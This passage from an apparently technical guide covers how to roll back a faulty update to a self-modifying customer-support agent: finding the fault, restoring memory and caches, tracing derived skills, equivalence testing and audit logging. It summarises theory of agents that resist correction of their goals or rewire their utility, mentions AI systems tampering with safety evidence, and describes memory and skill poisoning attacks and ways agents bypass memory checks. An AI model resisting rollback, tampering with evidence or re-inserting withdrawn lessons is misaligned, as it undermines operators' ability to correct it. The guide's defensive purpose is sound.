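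If the changes came one after another, the operator can use binary search to find where the fault began. Suppose the system has produced 19 checkpoints since the last good version. The operator tests the middle one, then searches the later checkpoints if it is sound or the earlier ones if it is faulty. Five tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint, but a single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. For a 95% chance that all five results are right, each test needs to be about 99% reliable. If the fault raises the violation rate on difficult disputes from 10% to 20%, that reliability requires about 540 disputes per version in each test.

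Searching by halves can mislead when changes do harm mainly in combination. Suppose the new refund passage alone raises violations on difficult disputes from 10% to 11%, the new lessons alone do the same, and together they raise them to 20%. An engineer who adds the changes to the old version one at a time will find both nearly harmless, while one who removes them from the new version one at a time will find that removing either eliminates almost all of the increase.

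Testing all four combinations of the two changes would reveal the interaction. Three changes have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so testing every combination is practical only for the few changes that remain under suspicion. The operator can restore the old version first and study a copy of the faulty one, so the search doesn't have to delay the response.

### Why the updated system should not decide

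The operator could simply ask the updated agent whether to keep the update. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, provide a theoretical reason to distrust its answer. In their model, an agent acts in steps, and each action can affect the world and also change the agent itself. It can change its policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions, or its utility function, which scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and so represents its goal. The agent tries to maximise its total score, with later steps counting for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent:

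| Agent | Scores the future by | Effect of self-modification on later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Ignored in the main version | Changes its goal to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Ignored | Is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Taken into account | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

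The hedonistic agent can replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a score of 1. If each step counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before, its total score is 1/(1 − *γ*), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it do this. The program can then get the highest score without winning at chess, as long as it prevents anyone from changing the function back.

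The realistic agent would refuse that change because a version of itself that no longer cared about chess would win fewer games. This is reassuring if its present goal is right. But Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent will resist if the designers specified the goal wrongly and want to correct it.

Neither the updated agent nor its old version should decide whether to roll back, because each would judge the choice by its own goal. Suppose the update has shifted the support agent's goal from solving problems within the rules to getting high ratings. A realistic agent would judge a rollback by its effect on ratings. If generous refunds raise ratings, it would favour keeping the update, even if it had never tried to deceive anyone. The old version would judge by the old goal, and could favour a rollback even when the update had corrected a mistake in that goal.

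The theory makes the strong assumptions that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, knows what each change will do, and always chooses the best action by its own measure. The proofs cover only changes the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave out the case in which someone else changes the goal back, so they do not model a rollback. A language-model agent also might not pursue one consistent goal. The theory explains how a conflict of interest could arise, but it does not predict that a support agent will resist a rollback.

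A more practical argument needs none of these assumptions. The lessons that lead the agent to approve a wrong refund may also lead it to judge the refund correct. Similarly, Gong and colleagues describe how developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using outputs it selected earlier. Anthropic's policy also considers the risk that AI systems inside AI companies could deliberately manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. Once such systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, the policy calls for careful analysis of whether they have tampered with key evidence.

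The agent's own report can still be useful. The agent may identify the stored lesson it was following when it approved a refund, and staff can test that by removing the lesson and replaying the request. A report of a problem is also more informative than an all-clear. Suppose that, in tests with planted faults, faulty versions report a problem 30% of the time and sound versions 5% of the time. A report of a problem then multiplies the odds of a fault by six. If the chance of a fault was 5% beforehand, such a report raises it to 24%, which is above the one-in-six threshold, while an all-clear lowers it only to 3.7%.

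The operator has to keep measuring how often versions report their own faults, because if reporting faults makes a version more likely to be withdrawn, the versions that remain in use will tend to be those that report fewer of their faults.

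## Restoring the earlier version

Restoring the support agent's old prompt takes a minute. The rest of the rollback takes longer because the agent's memory has changed since the update took effect, the agent may have built other things from the update, and some of its actions have already affected customers. The operator also has to keep enough of the faulty version to study it later.

### The restoration sequence

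The operator can work in this order:

1. Stop further self-modification. The operator switches off new proposals, training runs and the writing of lessons to memory, since the agent could otherwise add lessons while staff are removing the old ones. New customer notes can go into a separate file for now.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the live prompt, memory, tool versions and logs, and list the version running on each server.
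3. Limit permissions. Staff approve every refund until the restoration is complete. If customers are suffering serious harm, this should come first, because it takes only seconds.
4. Send new requests to the earlier version.
5. Deal with conversations already in progress.
6. Restore every part in the recovery package.
7. Clear the caches, which hold earlier results for reuse.
8. Compare the fingerprint of every part on every server with the recovery package.

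Behavioural tests come next, and the agent gets its normal permissions back only after passing them.

Preserving evidence comes early because restoration can destroy it. In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining suspect records and capturing their lineage before anyone deletes them. A quarantined record still exists, but the agent cannot retrieve it.

New requests can move immediately only if a complete copy of the earlier version is already running, perhaps on servers that the operator kept for a comparison group. Otherwise, the operator has to assemble the earlier version on idle servers and check its fingerprints there before switching traffic to it. Replacing the parts one at a time on live servers is riskier because the old prompt would run for a while with the new memory, a combination that nobody has tested.

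If a typical conversation contains five requests and lasts ten minutes, the support agent has about 140 conversations open at any moment. Moving them all to the earlier version is not entirely safe. The updated agent may have promised a refund that breaks the rules, and the earlier version could read that promise in the conversation and treat it as settled. Conversations about delivery times can finish on the updated version, without access to refunds. Staff should take over any that involve a refund, and the company has to decide whether to honour the agent's promises.

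A payment may also be half finished. If the agent has sent a refund instruction and received no answer, sending it again could pay the customer twice. Chen and colleagues describe AID-Guard, a system that keeps the original authorisation on hold while the outcome is unknown and allows a second attempt only after confirmation that the first had no effect. Staff can apply the same rule by checking the payment provider's records before they retry or cancel a payment.

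### Restoring each part

| Part | How the operator restores it | What happens if the updated part stays |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | Load the earlier checkpoint or unload the adapter | The agent keeps the refund habits it learned in training |
| Prompt | Put back the full text, including text that other code inserts | The agent follows a mixture of old and new refund rules |
| Memory | Restore a snapshot or remove the affected entries | Stored lessons contradict the restored refund passage |
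| Tools | Reinstall the earlier versions and their settings | A familiar command may do something new, such as refunding postage as well |
| Permissions | Reset the limits and cancel access keys issued since activation | The agent can pay refunds larger than anyone tested it with |
| Routing | Change every rule, including those for retries and scheduled jobs | Overnight jobs continue to run on the update |

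An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. The operator can unload it, but if someone has merged it into the model, the operator needs the checkpoint from before the merge. Chen and colleagues stress that the operator also needs to know which services loaded the adapter. They would call the rollback complete only if inherited adapters, caches and other agents that used its results also pass tests.

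Caches are easy to forget because they are not part of any version. The support agent may keep saved answers to common questions, plans for common tasks and an index for searching its memory. The model also stores intermediate calculations for text it has already read, so it doesn't have to repeat them every turn. A conversation that resumes from these calculations can still be influenced by a lesson that staff have deleted. Chen and colleagues mention a method, KVEraser, that removes only the harmful part of such a cache. For a rollback, emptying the caches is simpler, and the main drawback is slower replies for a while.

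### How a reversal spread the fault at Knight Capital

When the trading firm Knight Capital's software failed on 1 August 2012, the firm made the failure worse by removing its new code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which followed an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in detail.

Knight had a router that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to trading venues. In late July, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, the marker on an order that activated it. Power Peg had since become dangerous, because it needed a count of the shares already traded to stop when an order was complete, and Knight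 had moved the counting code in 2005 without retesting Power Peg.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent out small orders without stopping. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

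In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. The SEC puts Knight's loss at over $460 million but does not say how much of it the attempted reversal caused. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges over its safeguards (SEC, 2013).

The old code had presumably done no harm for years because no orders carried the flag. Removing the new code brought the old code back while orders still carried the flag. The support agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the update marks a customer's record with "R" after staff have checked a refund, but in the earlier version "R" is left over from an old promotion and means "refund without asking". The restored version would then refund every customer whose record the update had marked. The operator can find such conflicts by running the earlier version on a copy of current data with payments switched off.

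From about 8:01 AM, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the cause.

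A missed server can be hard to detect from an AI agent's results. Suppose the support agent runs on 40 servers and staff restore 39. The last one would handle 2,500 requests a day at the doubled violation rate, and the overall rate would be 0.1025% instead of 0.1%. By the sample-size formula for a canary, detecting that difference would require each group to receive about 20 million requests, or 200 days of the agent's entire traffic. Comparing fingerprints would find the server almost immediately. The list of servers to check should come from the program that distributes requests, because a list kept by hand could omit the same server that staff forgot.

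### A whole snapshot or selected entries

Lonkar gives two ways to restore a memory that an update has changed. The operator can return to a snapshot or apply a reversible migration, which undoes the recorded changes. For the support agent, returning to a snapshot would replace the whole memory, while a reversible migration would remove only the entries the update affected.

Suppose the update was live for four days and the agent stored 2,000 entries a day, for a total of 8,000, of which 50 were harmful lessons. Restoring the snapshot removes all 50, along with 7,950 good entries. Removing entries by label keeps the good ones, but staff may find only 45 of the harmful lessons. If the agent retrieves each of the remaining five in 0.5% of requests, and never two at once, 2.5% of requests would still include a harmful lesson, or 2,500 out of 100,000 a day.

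Restoring a snapshot can also bring back records that someone deleted for a good reason. If a customer asked the company on the second day to delete a phone number, the restored memory would contain it again. The operator therefore has to repeat every deletion made since the snapshot.

A compromise is to restore the snapshot and then add selected entries back. Staff leave out any entry they cannot classify, whereas they would keep it if they were only removing entries known to be harmful. The support agent's operator could add back facts that came directly from a customer or the order system, such as a new delivery address, but not conclusions the updated agent drew, such as "this customer is entitled to refunds". This takes more work than restoring the snapshot alone, but seems the best choice when wrong refunds matter more than a few lost notes.

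In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a program that restores a whole memory without knowing what an update wrote. The memory keeps every version of every entry and a map of which version of each is active. Before an update, the program saves a copy of the map. To recover, it puts the saved map back in a single operation and marks the displaced versions as rolled back. It then closes and reopens the database, checks that the map matches the saved copy, and confirms that every entry in the map exists.

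The program needs the whole map because one change can affect several stored items. For example, an update that changes a return period from 14 to 30 days may write a new version of the entry, change the pointer to the active version and add an event to the history. Cui and colleagues deliberately damaged several items at once in memories built from two collections of long conversations. Their program restored the complete map, while undoing a single item left a mixture of old and new items.

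The faults were controlled, and recovery started only when another program triggered it. The method does not cover several agents writing at once, repeated faults or damage to the saved map. Like any snapshot, it also deactivates useful notes, but the versions remain in storage, so the evidence is preserved and the operator can reactivate selected notes.

### Finding what the update left behind

Restoring the memory is not enough if the agent has used a bad lesson to build something else. A derivation record shows what each item came from, so that staff can trace these descendants. Suppose that nobody notices the support agent's decline for a month, and the record then contains these items:

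| Item | Derived from | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: "offer a full refund for any late parcel" | The update | Withdraws it |
| Skill: a procedure for late-parcel complaints | The memory and an older note on tracking parcels | Quarantines it and rebuilds it from the older note |
| 3,000 conversations that used the skill | The skill | Removes them from the training data and checks their refunds |
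| Adapter | These conversations and 7,000 others | Unloads it and trains a new one without the 3,000 |

To find the descendants, a program looks for every item that lists the update as a source. It finds the memory, then looks for items derived from the memory, and repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

The adapter is the hardest to repair. Deleting the 3,000 conversations from the training data doesn't change weights that the company has already trained on them. Keeping only the conversations that look harmless may also be unsafe. Gong and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning", in which one model acquired another's trait by training on data the other had generated, even though the data did not openly show the trait. The operator should therefore exclude all 3,000 conversations, including those in which the agent correctly refused a refund.

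If no record links the skill to the memory, the search stops at the memory and misses the skill, the conversations and the adapter. The operator can reduce this risk by having a separate program record everything in the model's input whenever the agent creates a lasting item. This flags too many items as possible descendants of the update, because the agent may have ignored most of that input, but staff can narrow the list by testing. If no links were recorded at all, the operator can still limit the search to items created or changed after activation, since only those can be descendants.

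Similar behaviour is weaker evidence. Two skills may both be too generous because one came from the other, or because the agent learned both from the same customer ratings. Gong and colleagues note that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that the fault passed between them, and they call for both a record of origin and independent tests of each descendant. If the ratings are the common cause, withdrawing one skill will not fix the other, and the agent may relearn the same behaviour.

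Chen and colleagues say a rollback should cover the original memory and any summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outside effects derived from it. They would measure completeness against all of these descendants that are found, not just the item first reported. The operator should state which descendants staff repaired and tested, which they could not reach, and what remains uncertain. For example, if the support agent had shared its late-parcel skill with a supplier's agent, the operator could report that the copy existed but not that it had been deleted.

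Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants. In the nearest example they discuss, a system called SafeEvolve withdrew risky skills, and agents did not retrieve them again in the tests. This shows that a system can successfully withdraw a skill, but the tests did not check whether the skill's effects remain in anything built from it.

### Dependency records in MemTX

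Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a memory system that records dependencies and uses them for repair. It is separate from MemTxn despite the similar name. Each record lists the records it came from and has a type, such as a belief, a summary or a tool action. When someone withdraws a record, the program follows the links to all its descendants and handles each according to its type:

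- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, customer profiles, index entries and shared copies, which the agent can later rebuild from sound sources.
- It marks reversible tool actions for compensation and records irreversible ones as "leaked".

In the paper's running example, a support agent uses a faulty lookup result to conclude that order 841 qualifies for a refund. Withdrawing that belief also quarantines the customer profile based on it and flags any refund already paid. MemTX tries to prevent some of these cases by blocking irreversible actions while a new belief is waiting to be checked.

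Li and colleagues checked the program in about 5.5 million small configurations and found no remaining case in which the repair missed a recorded descendant. Earlier checking had exposed a bug of this kind, which they fixed. They also tested MemTX against eight alternatives with five language models. In 24 simulated refund episodes per model, only MemTX avoided every irreversible action based on a wrong value across all five models. This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues designed the test cases themselves and used simulated tools.

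In the tests, every method also failed, with every model, in all the cases where the agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a copy when the agent names its source, but the agent could copy the text without naming the source, which left MemTX with no link to follow. A self-modifying agent could lose track of a bad lesson in the same way, by restating it in a new note.

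When MemTX correctly rejected an outdated entry, agents could also get it accepted by resubmitting it in a new transaction, where the program no longer recognised it as late. Resubmitting defeated every method with three of the five models. The support agent might similarly write back a lesson that staff had just removed, which is a reason to keep memory writes off throughout the restoration.

### Effects outside the system

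After four days at the doubled rate, the support agent has committed about 800 violations. Half of them would probably have happened without the update, but nobody can tell which half, so the operator should review them all. An evaluator that catches 90% of violations will miss about 80, some of which staff can find in the payment records.

Some effects are reversible only for a limited time. Staff can cancel a refund that the provider has not yet paid or correct an order that has not left the warehouse. They should handle these cases first, even if they involve less money, because the effects will soon become irreversible. MemTX does not handle such deadlines, since it classes each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible. Li and colleagues say their system cannot represent, for example, a refund that becomes irreversible once it settles.

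Once a wrong refund has reached the customer, the company needs a compensating action, such as asking for the money back. This may do more harm than the original mistake. A customer who received $15 too much did nothing wrong and may have spent it, so the company could reasonably accept the loss. If the agent wrongly refused a refund, staff can pay it now and apologise for the delay. MemTX only logs that compensation is due, so a person or another program has to carry it out. Each case needs a reference number that the payment system will accept only once, because staff who restart an interrupted batch could otherwise charge or pay the same customers twice.

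For other effects, the company can only tell the people affected. If the agent gave a customer's address to a stranger, the company can ask the stranger to delete it but cannot verify that they did. It should promptly tell the customer what the agent disclosed, when and to whom, as far as privacy law allows. A customer hiding from a former partner may need to act the same day, so the company should not wait until it has restored the agent.

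## Testing what survives and resuming updates

Matching fingerprints show that the support agent's operator has put the right files on every server, but not that the agent behaves as it did before the update. Staff may have overlooked a cache, or a skill built from a withdrawn lesson. The company that hosts the model may have changed it in the meantime. If staff added some entries back to the restored memory, the agent is running with a combination nobody has tested. Customers who got generous refunds last week may also press harder for them this week.

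### Tallam's experiment

Tallam tested the effect of restoring an agent's visible instructions without changing its memory. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and its instructions included a short "self-description". The baseline description told it to be careful, thorough and open about what it did not know. An edited description told it to be concise and decisive and to keep caveats to a minimum.

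In the experiment, the edited agent built up a memory by repeatedly receiving five messages about a team's preferences and deciding which exchanges to store. One message was a request to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. In each of four conditions, the agent then gave advice on five ambiguous problems: rolling out a security patch with incomplete data, handling a suspicious payment, telling a customer about a possible data breach, approving a contract with a vague clause, and releasing a barely tested software fix.

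A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. "Trait strength" measures how strongly an answer showed the concise, action-first style of the edited description. "Match" measures how well the answer fitted the description the agent had at the time.

| Condition | Description | Memory | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Trait strength | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
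| Control | Baseline | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Kept | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Baseline | Kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Residual drift is the change in behaviour that remains after a rollback. Tallam expresses it as a share of the original change, called the hysteresis ratio:

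*H* = (reverted − baseline) / (edited − baseline) = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 means the revert fully restored the old behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means it undid none of the shift. Here 68% of the shift remained. The same calculation gives 65% for action bias but 94% for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so an operator who measured only one trait could seriously underestimate what was left.

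The experiment is small. It used one agent program, one family of models, five hand-written tasks and a model as the judge. It also reverted only the self-description, so it did not test restoring weights.

The cause of the drift is uncertain too. The reverted agent differed from the control only in what its memory added to the input, but the stored messages contained requests for speed. An agent that had never received the edited description might have picked up much the same style from those messages. Checking this would require a comparison that is missing here, with an agent that stored the same messages under the baseline description.

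Tallam then ran a second test without a judge, on GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It used ten tasks, three runs of each, and a fixed memory of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. A program measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of the control's answer to the same task. By this measure, the ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

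Those figures measure how far the answers were from the control but not in which direction they differed, so they are not confirmation. The reverted answers were about as far from the control as answers given under the edited description with no memory, and Tallam accepts that any change to the input might have a similar effect. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 575 after the revert, possibly because the model imitated the short answers in its memory. Even harmless notes can apparently change how an agent behaves, so the support agent's operator should test the agent with its restored memory in place. A planned follow-up of 2,700 answers includes filler text of the same length as the memory, which should help separate the effect of the memory's content from that of extra text.

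### Comparing the restored agent with the reference version

The operator can run the restored agent beside a clean copy of the reference version, with payments switched off in both. The support agent is being restored to the reference version itself, so the two should behave almost identically. If the restored version was approved several updates after the reference, the operator needs a clean copy of each.

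The reference version should run again on the day of the test. Its old scores are still useful because if both systems now score worse than the reference did originally, something outside the update has probably changed, such as the hosted model or the evaluator. Running the reference twice also shows how much two runs of the same version differ by chance. Tallam's second test did not measure this variation because it compared each control answer with itself.

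Most of the test cases should be fresh, meaning that nobody has used them to develop an update or investigate the fault. Lonkar would log every use of a test case, because a case is no longer fresh once its result has influenced a change. The test should also include the refund disputes that exposed the fault. Staff have studied those disputes closely and may have removed only the lessons that those disputes triggered, so the operator should score them separately and not let a good result on them offset a bad result on fresh disputes.

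Some test cases should check for indirect influence. Chen and colleagues warn that a summary may omit a deleted text but preserve its implication. They describe SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns harmful records into skills. In one setting, 80% of the attacks that worked through these skills still worked after the source records were gone. For the support agent, staff could search the memory by meaning instead of exact words, have the agent write its customer summaries again, and try complaints that might trigger a related skill.

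The restored agent has to be compared with the reference version, not with perfect behaviour. In SkillMisevo-Bench, another test that Chen and colleagues discuss, 16.0% of attacks succeeded in a new session even when the agent had learned from no malicious tasks, and 35.3% succeeded after it had learned from three. An operator who found a 16% failure rate after a rollback would be wrong to blame it on leftovers from the update, because the agent fails that often without them.

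### Evidence of equivalence

Suppose the operator runs 1,000 ordinary requests through each version and finds no statistically significant difference. This is almost no evidence of recovery. Even if the fault were still fully present, the operator would expect only two violations from the restored agent and one from the reference, and an exact test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 98% of the time.

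A perfect score is not much better, because 1,000 requests without a violation rule out only violation rates above 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and the faulty version's rate was 0.2%. Even 3,000 requests without a violation rule out only rates above 0.1%. Lonkar reports the same limit for 3,000 simulated campaigns in which no harmful update passed.

An equivalence test assumes the restored version is meaningfully different until the data show otherwise. The operator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the versions. The restored version passes only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

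The support agent's fault raised violations on difficult refund disputes from 10% to 20%, so a margin of 3 percentage points would be reasonable. Three possible results show how an equivalence test differs from an ordinary one:

| Disputes per version | Violations, reference | Violations, restored | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
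|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | −3.5 to 11.5 | No | Not shown |
| 2,200 | 10% | 10.5% | −1.0 to 2.0 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 10% | 11% | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 disputes, the interval includes both no difference and the full 10-point fault. With 20,000, the operator can detect a real difference and show that it is too small to matter.

With about 2,200 disputes per version, a truly identical version has a 90% chance of passing. Running the same disputes through both versions can reduce that number because it removes some of the variation between cases. If the versions get different results on only 6% of disputes, about 720 are enough.

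Lonkar's tests for protected measures are one-sided because an update that improves safety is welcome. After a rollback, the operator should also investigate unexpected improvements. A restored agent that breaks fewer refund rules than the reference may be refusing refunds that customers are owed, or its refund tool may not be working.

The operator has to set the margin before seeing any results, as with a tolerated decline. If the test is inconclusive, staff keep approving refunds by hand. They can add cases only under a plan made beforehand, since repeated checks distort this test as they do an ordinary canary test.

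### How the same fault can return

A rollback restores the system but not necessarily the process that produced the bad update. Gong and colleagues describe a round of self-improvement with four main elements: the system's current state *S*, the experience *X* it has gathered, an updater *U* that uses both to generate candidate updates, and an evaluator *J* that guides the choice among them. The chosen update produces the next state.

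Rolling back resets *S*. If *X*, *U* and *J* are unchanged, the updater is as likely as before to generate the same candidate, and the evaluator will give it the same high score. Suppose the support agent's updater proposes a similar refund passage in one weekly round out of four. With the original review, which had about a 41% chance of missing the doubled rate, the fault would have about a 10% chance of passing each week and about a two in three chance of passing within ten weeks.

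The odds may even be worse than before the first update, because *X* has grown. The faulty version handled 400,000 requests in four days, and many of the customers it overpaid were presumably satisfied. An updater that learns from ratings now has more data linking generous refunds to high ratings.

The operator can find out which element is responsible by running the updater on an isolated copy. Gong and colleagues suggest keeping the evaluator fixed while varying the experience, then having different evaluators score the same candidates. If the generous refund passages stop appearing once staff remove certain conversations, the problem is mainly in the data. If a corrected evaluator rejects candidates that the old one accepted, the selection rule was at fault, possibly along with the data.

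### Conditions for resuming updates

The restored agent can serve customers for as long as necessary with self-modification switched off. This costs the company some improvements but gives staff time to meet five conditions:

1. **They have identified the cause.** Staff should be able to produce the fault in a copy of the agent by adding the suspected lesson, and stop it by taking the lesson out.
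2. **They have added a test for the fault.** Gong and colleagues would keep each confirmed failure as a permanent test with its own version number. Staff can check the test itself by confirming that the withdrawn version fails it and the reference version passes.
3. **They have quarantined the source data.** These include the conversations from which the agent made the update, which took place before activation, as well as the 400,000 requests handled afterwards.
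4. **They have corrected the update procedure.** Chen and colleagues recommend checking first whether a candidate is permissible and only then ranking the permissible ones by usefulness. The support agent's program could discard any candidate that approves refunds above the limit before it compares customer ratings.
5. **The next update passes its own audit and a fresh canary.** The earlier canary results describe a different version.

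Quarantine can also make a system less useful. In tests that Chen and colleagues report, SafeEvolve, which withdraws risky skills, reduced the share of attacks that carried over into new sessions from 21.33% to 4.00%, but success on useful tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.33% to 40.67%. The support agent may similarly lose sound lessons about late parcels along with the bad ones. If the cause is clear, staff can release the unaffected conversations later.

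The operator can check the corrected procedure by running it on the quarantined experience in an isolated copy. If the refund passage used to appear in a quarter of rounds and does not appear in 20 new runs, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is now below about 14%. This is a clear improvement, but it does not prove that the fault is gone.

The operator must also decide how much information about the failure to give the updater. Chen and colleagues argue that a store of experience containing only successes lacks the refusals, failures and corrections that show where a lesson stops being valid. The operator therefore has good reason to record the withdrawn update and why it was wrong. But if the updater has access to the test cases, it can tailor its next proposal to them. A sensible compromise is to give it the rule, such as the refund limit, and withhold the test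 cases.

Passing a test on the day of restoration shows only that the agent was sound that day. Chen and colleagues therefore propose letting the agent adapt again for a stated number of updates and repeating a fixed set of safety tests. The support agent's operator could run the same difficult disputes after each of the next ten updates and compare every result with the reference version. Ten clean results would still be consistent with a recurrence rate of up to about 26% per update, so the operator should report the number of updates tested rather than claim a permanent repair.

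Chen and colleagues list three possible explanations for a fault that returns: something from the old update survived, the agent learned the same behaviour from new experience, or the evaluator changed. Staff need to know which it was, because surviving material calls for another search for descendants, while newly learned behaviour suggests a problem in the update procedure.

### Why the error allowance must not start again

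Lonkar's method divides the total allowance for accepting an unfit update among successive tests, giving each test a smaller share than the last. When the total is 5%, the first test gets 3.04% and the eleventh gets 0.025%. If the operator restarted the count after a rollback, a proposal that should face the eleventh test would face one 121 times more lenient.

Restarting the count would also reduce the number of cases to score. In Lonkar's example, the tenth test needs 158,247 scored cases for each measure, but it would need only about half as many if the operator restarted the count after nine tests.

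But a rollback does not undo the earlier tests. Each was a chance to accept a bad update by luck, so the total risk has to include them all. Ten tests carry up to a 4.71% chance of accepting a bad update, so an operator who restarted the numbering after every ten would have a ceiling of about 24% after 50 tests. With continuous numbering, the ceiling after 50 tests is 4.94%, and it never exceeds 5%. Restarting after a rollback is particularly hard to justify because an update that passed the previous series of tests has just had to be withdrawn.

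Lonkar mentions fixing the number of tests in advance as an alternative. With 52 weekly tests a year, each could have an equal share of about 0.096%, which is larger than the shrinking shares from the sixth test onwards. A new allowance could start each January, provided the operator describes the promise as 5% a year. A calendar date is an acceptable reason for a new allowance because it does not depend on the test results.

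### What researchers have tested so far

Little published evidence shows whether repairs of this kind last. Most of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed covers letting material into an agent's memory, retrieving it, acting on it and blocking the immediate harm. Evidence is equally sparse on what happens once an agent starts adapting again and on repairing descendants.

They also compared 12 groups of benchmarks and related studies. Nearly all directly tested whether stored material could influence a later task. None directly tested rollback, and only two, the SafeEvolve study and EVOMAL, covered part of it. In EVOMAL, agents turned eight planted malicious skills into 31 to 64 new ones, depending on the model. EVOMAL tracked the spread of copies over five rounds while removing the originals, but did not show that anyone could delete all the copies.

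Chen and colleagues have low confidence in how they classified 549 of the survey's 683 papers, and they do not treat their comparison of benchmarks as an estimate for the whole field. A missing test does not prove that a system cannot recover, and companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

An operator can collect some of the missing evidence in a rehearsal. Chen and colleagues propose an eight-step evaluation that starts by placing material in an agent and letting the agent adapt. For the support agent, staff could plant a bad refund lesson in an isolated copy, let the copy build other lessons from it, and run unrelated requests for a while. They would then present a dispute that triggers the lesson, measure the violations, carry out the rollback and test the result. Finally, they would switch self-modification back on and check whether the lesson returns.

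## Keeping the audit log and reporting the incident

The audit log records approvals, changes, measurements and decisions, and the support agent cannot alter it. The agent's operator depends on this log if, months after the rollback, a customer complains about a disclosed address or a regulator asks why the update went live. By then some staff may have left, and others may remember the events differently.

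### What an outsider must be able to reconstruct

An outside investigator should be able to use the log to follow the update from its proposal to the tests after its withdrawal. For a canary, Lonkar would record the fingerprints of the new and old versions, the start and end times, the number of requests, the measured values, any alerts, the reason for a rollback and any compensating actions. For the audit before the canary, the log should identify the test cases, the evaluator's version and the scoring rules, and state whether the program that generates updates received any of the results. Language models can answer the same request differently, so the log should also include settings such as random seeds, time limits and retry rules.

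The log should also show who proposed the change, who measured it and who decided which risks were acceptable. Lonkar separates these three tasks. If an entry reads only "approved by the update service", an investigator can't tell whether any person accepted the risk.

The log needs similar detail for individual actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect. It distinguishes the model's output from the agent's decision and action. For the support agent, the text "refund issued", the decision to pay and the payment itself would be three entries. If the text has no matching payment, the agent reported a refund that never happened.

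Stored information can also gain influence without changing much. Suppose a customer writes that late parcels always qualify for a full refund. The agent saves this as a note, turns the note into a lesson and then pays refunds because of it. Chen and colleagues would identify the step where the information's role changed, here from a customer's claim to a payment rule. Derivation records link the items, but the log also has to record what each item was allowed to influence.

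A summary of the complete record for the support agent could look like this, with invented names, dates and figures:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | 1 June 2026, 02:10. The agent's self-review program proposed a new refund passage and 12 lessons, based on conversations from 25–31 May |
| Versions | Version 58 (fingerprint c902…) to replace version 57 (4be1…). Same hosted model, tools and permissions |
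| Evidence | Audit test 10. 1,000 past requests, 1 violation. Evaluator version 7. Tolerated rise of 0.02 percentage points, set on 28 May. The self-review program saw no results |
| Approval | 2 June, 15:30. M. Okafor, head of customer service |
| Canary | 3 June, 09:00, to 6 June, 09:00. 3,000 requests, 5 violations; 3 violations in an equal comparison group |
| Full activation | 8 June, 09:00, on all 40 servers |
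| First warning | 12 June, 08:20. Finance staff noticed too many refunds. The automatic monitor had raised no alarm |
| Restriction | 08:25. Staff approval for every refund |
| Measurement | 08:50. 540 difficult refund disputes on each version: 54 violations on version 57, 108 on version 58 |
| Decision | 08:55. L. Brandt, duty manager, ordered a rollback after considering a corrected prompt |
| Restoration | 08:56 self-modification off; 08:58 evidence copied; 09:00 new requests to version 57; 09:08 staff took over open refund conversations; 09:15 all parts restored, including the memory snapshot; 09:18 caches cleared; 09:22 fingerprints matched on all 40 servers |
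| Exposure | 403,000 requests, including the canary. About 800 violations, of which staff found 720 |
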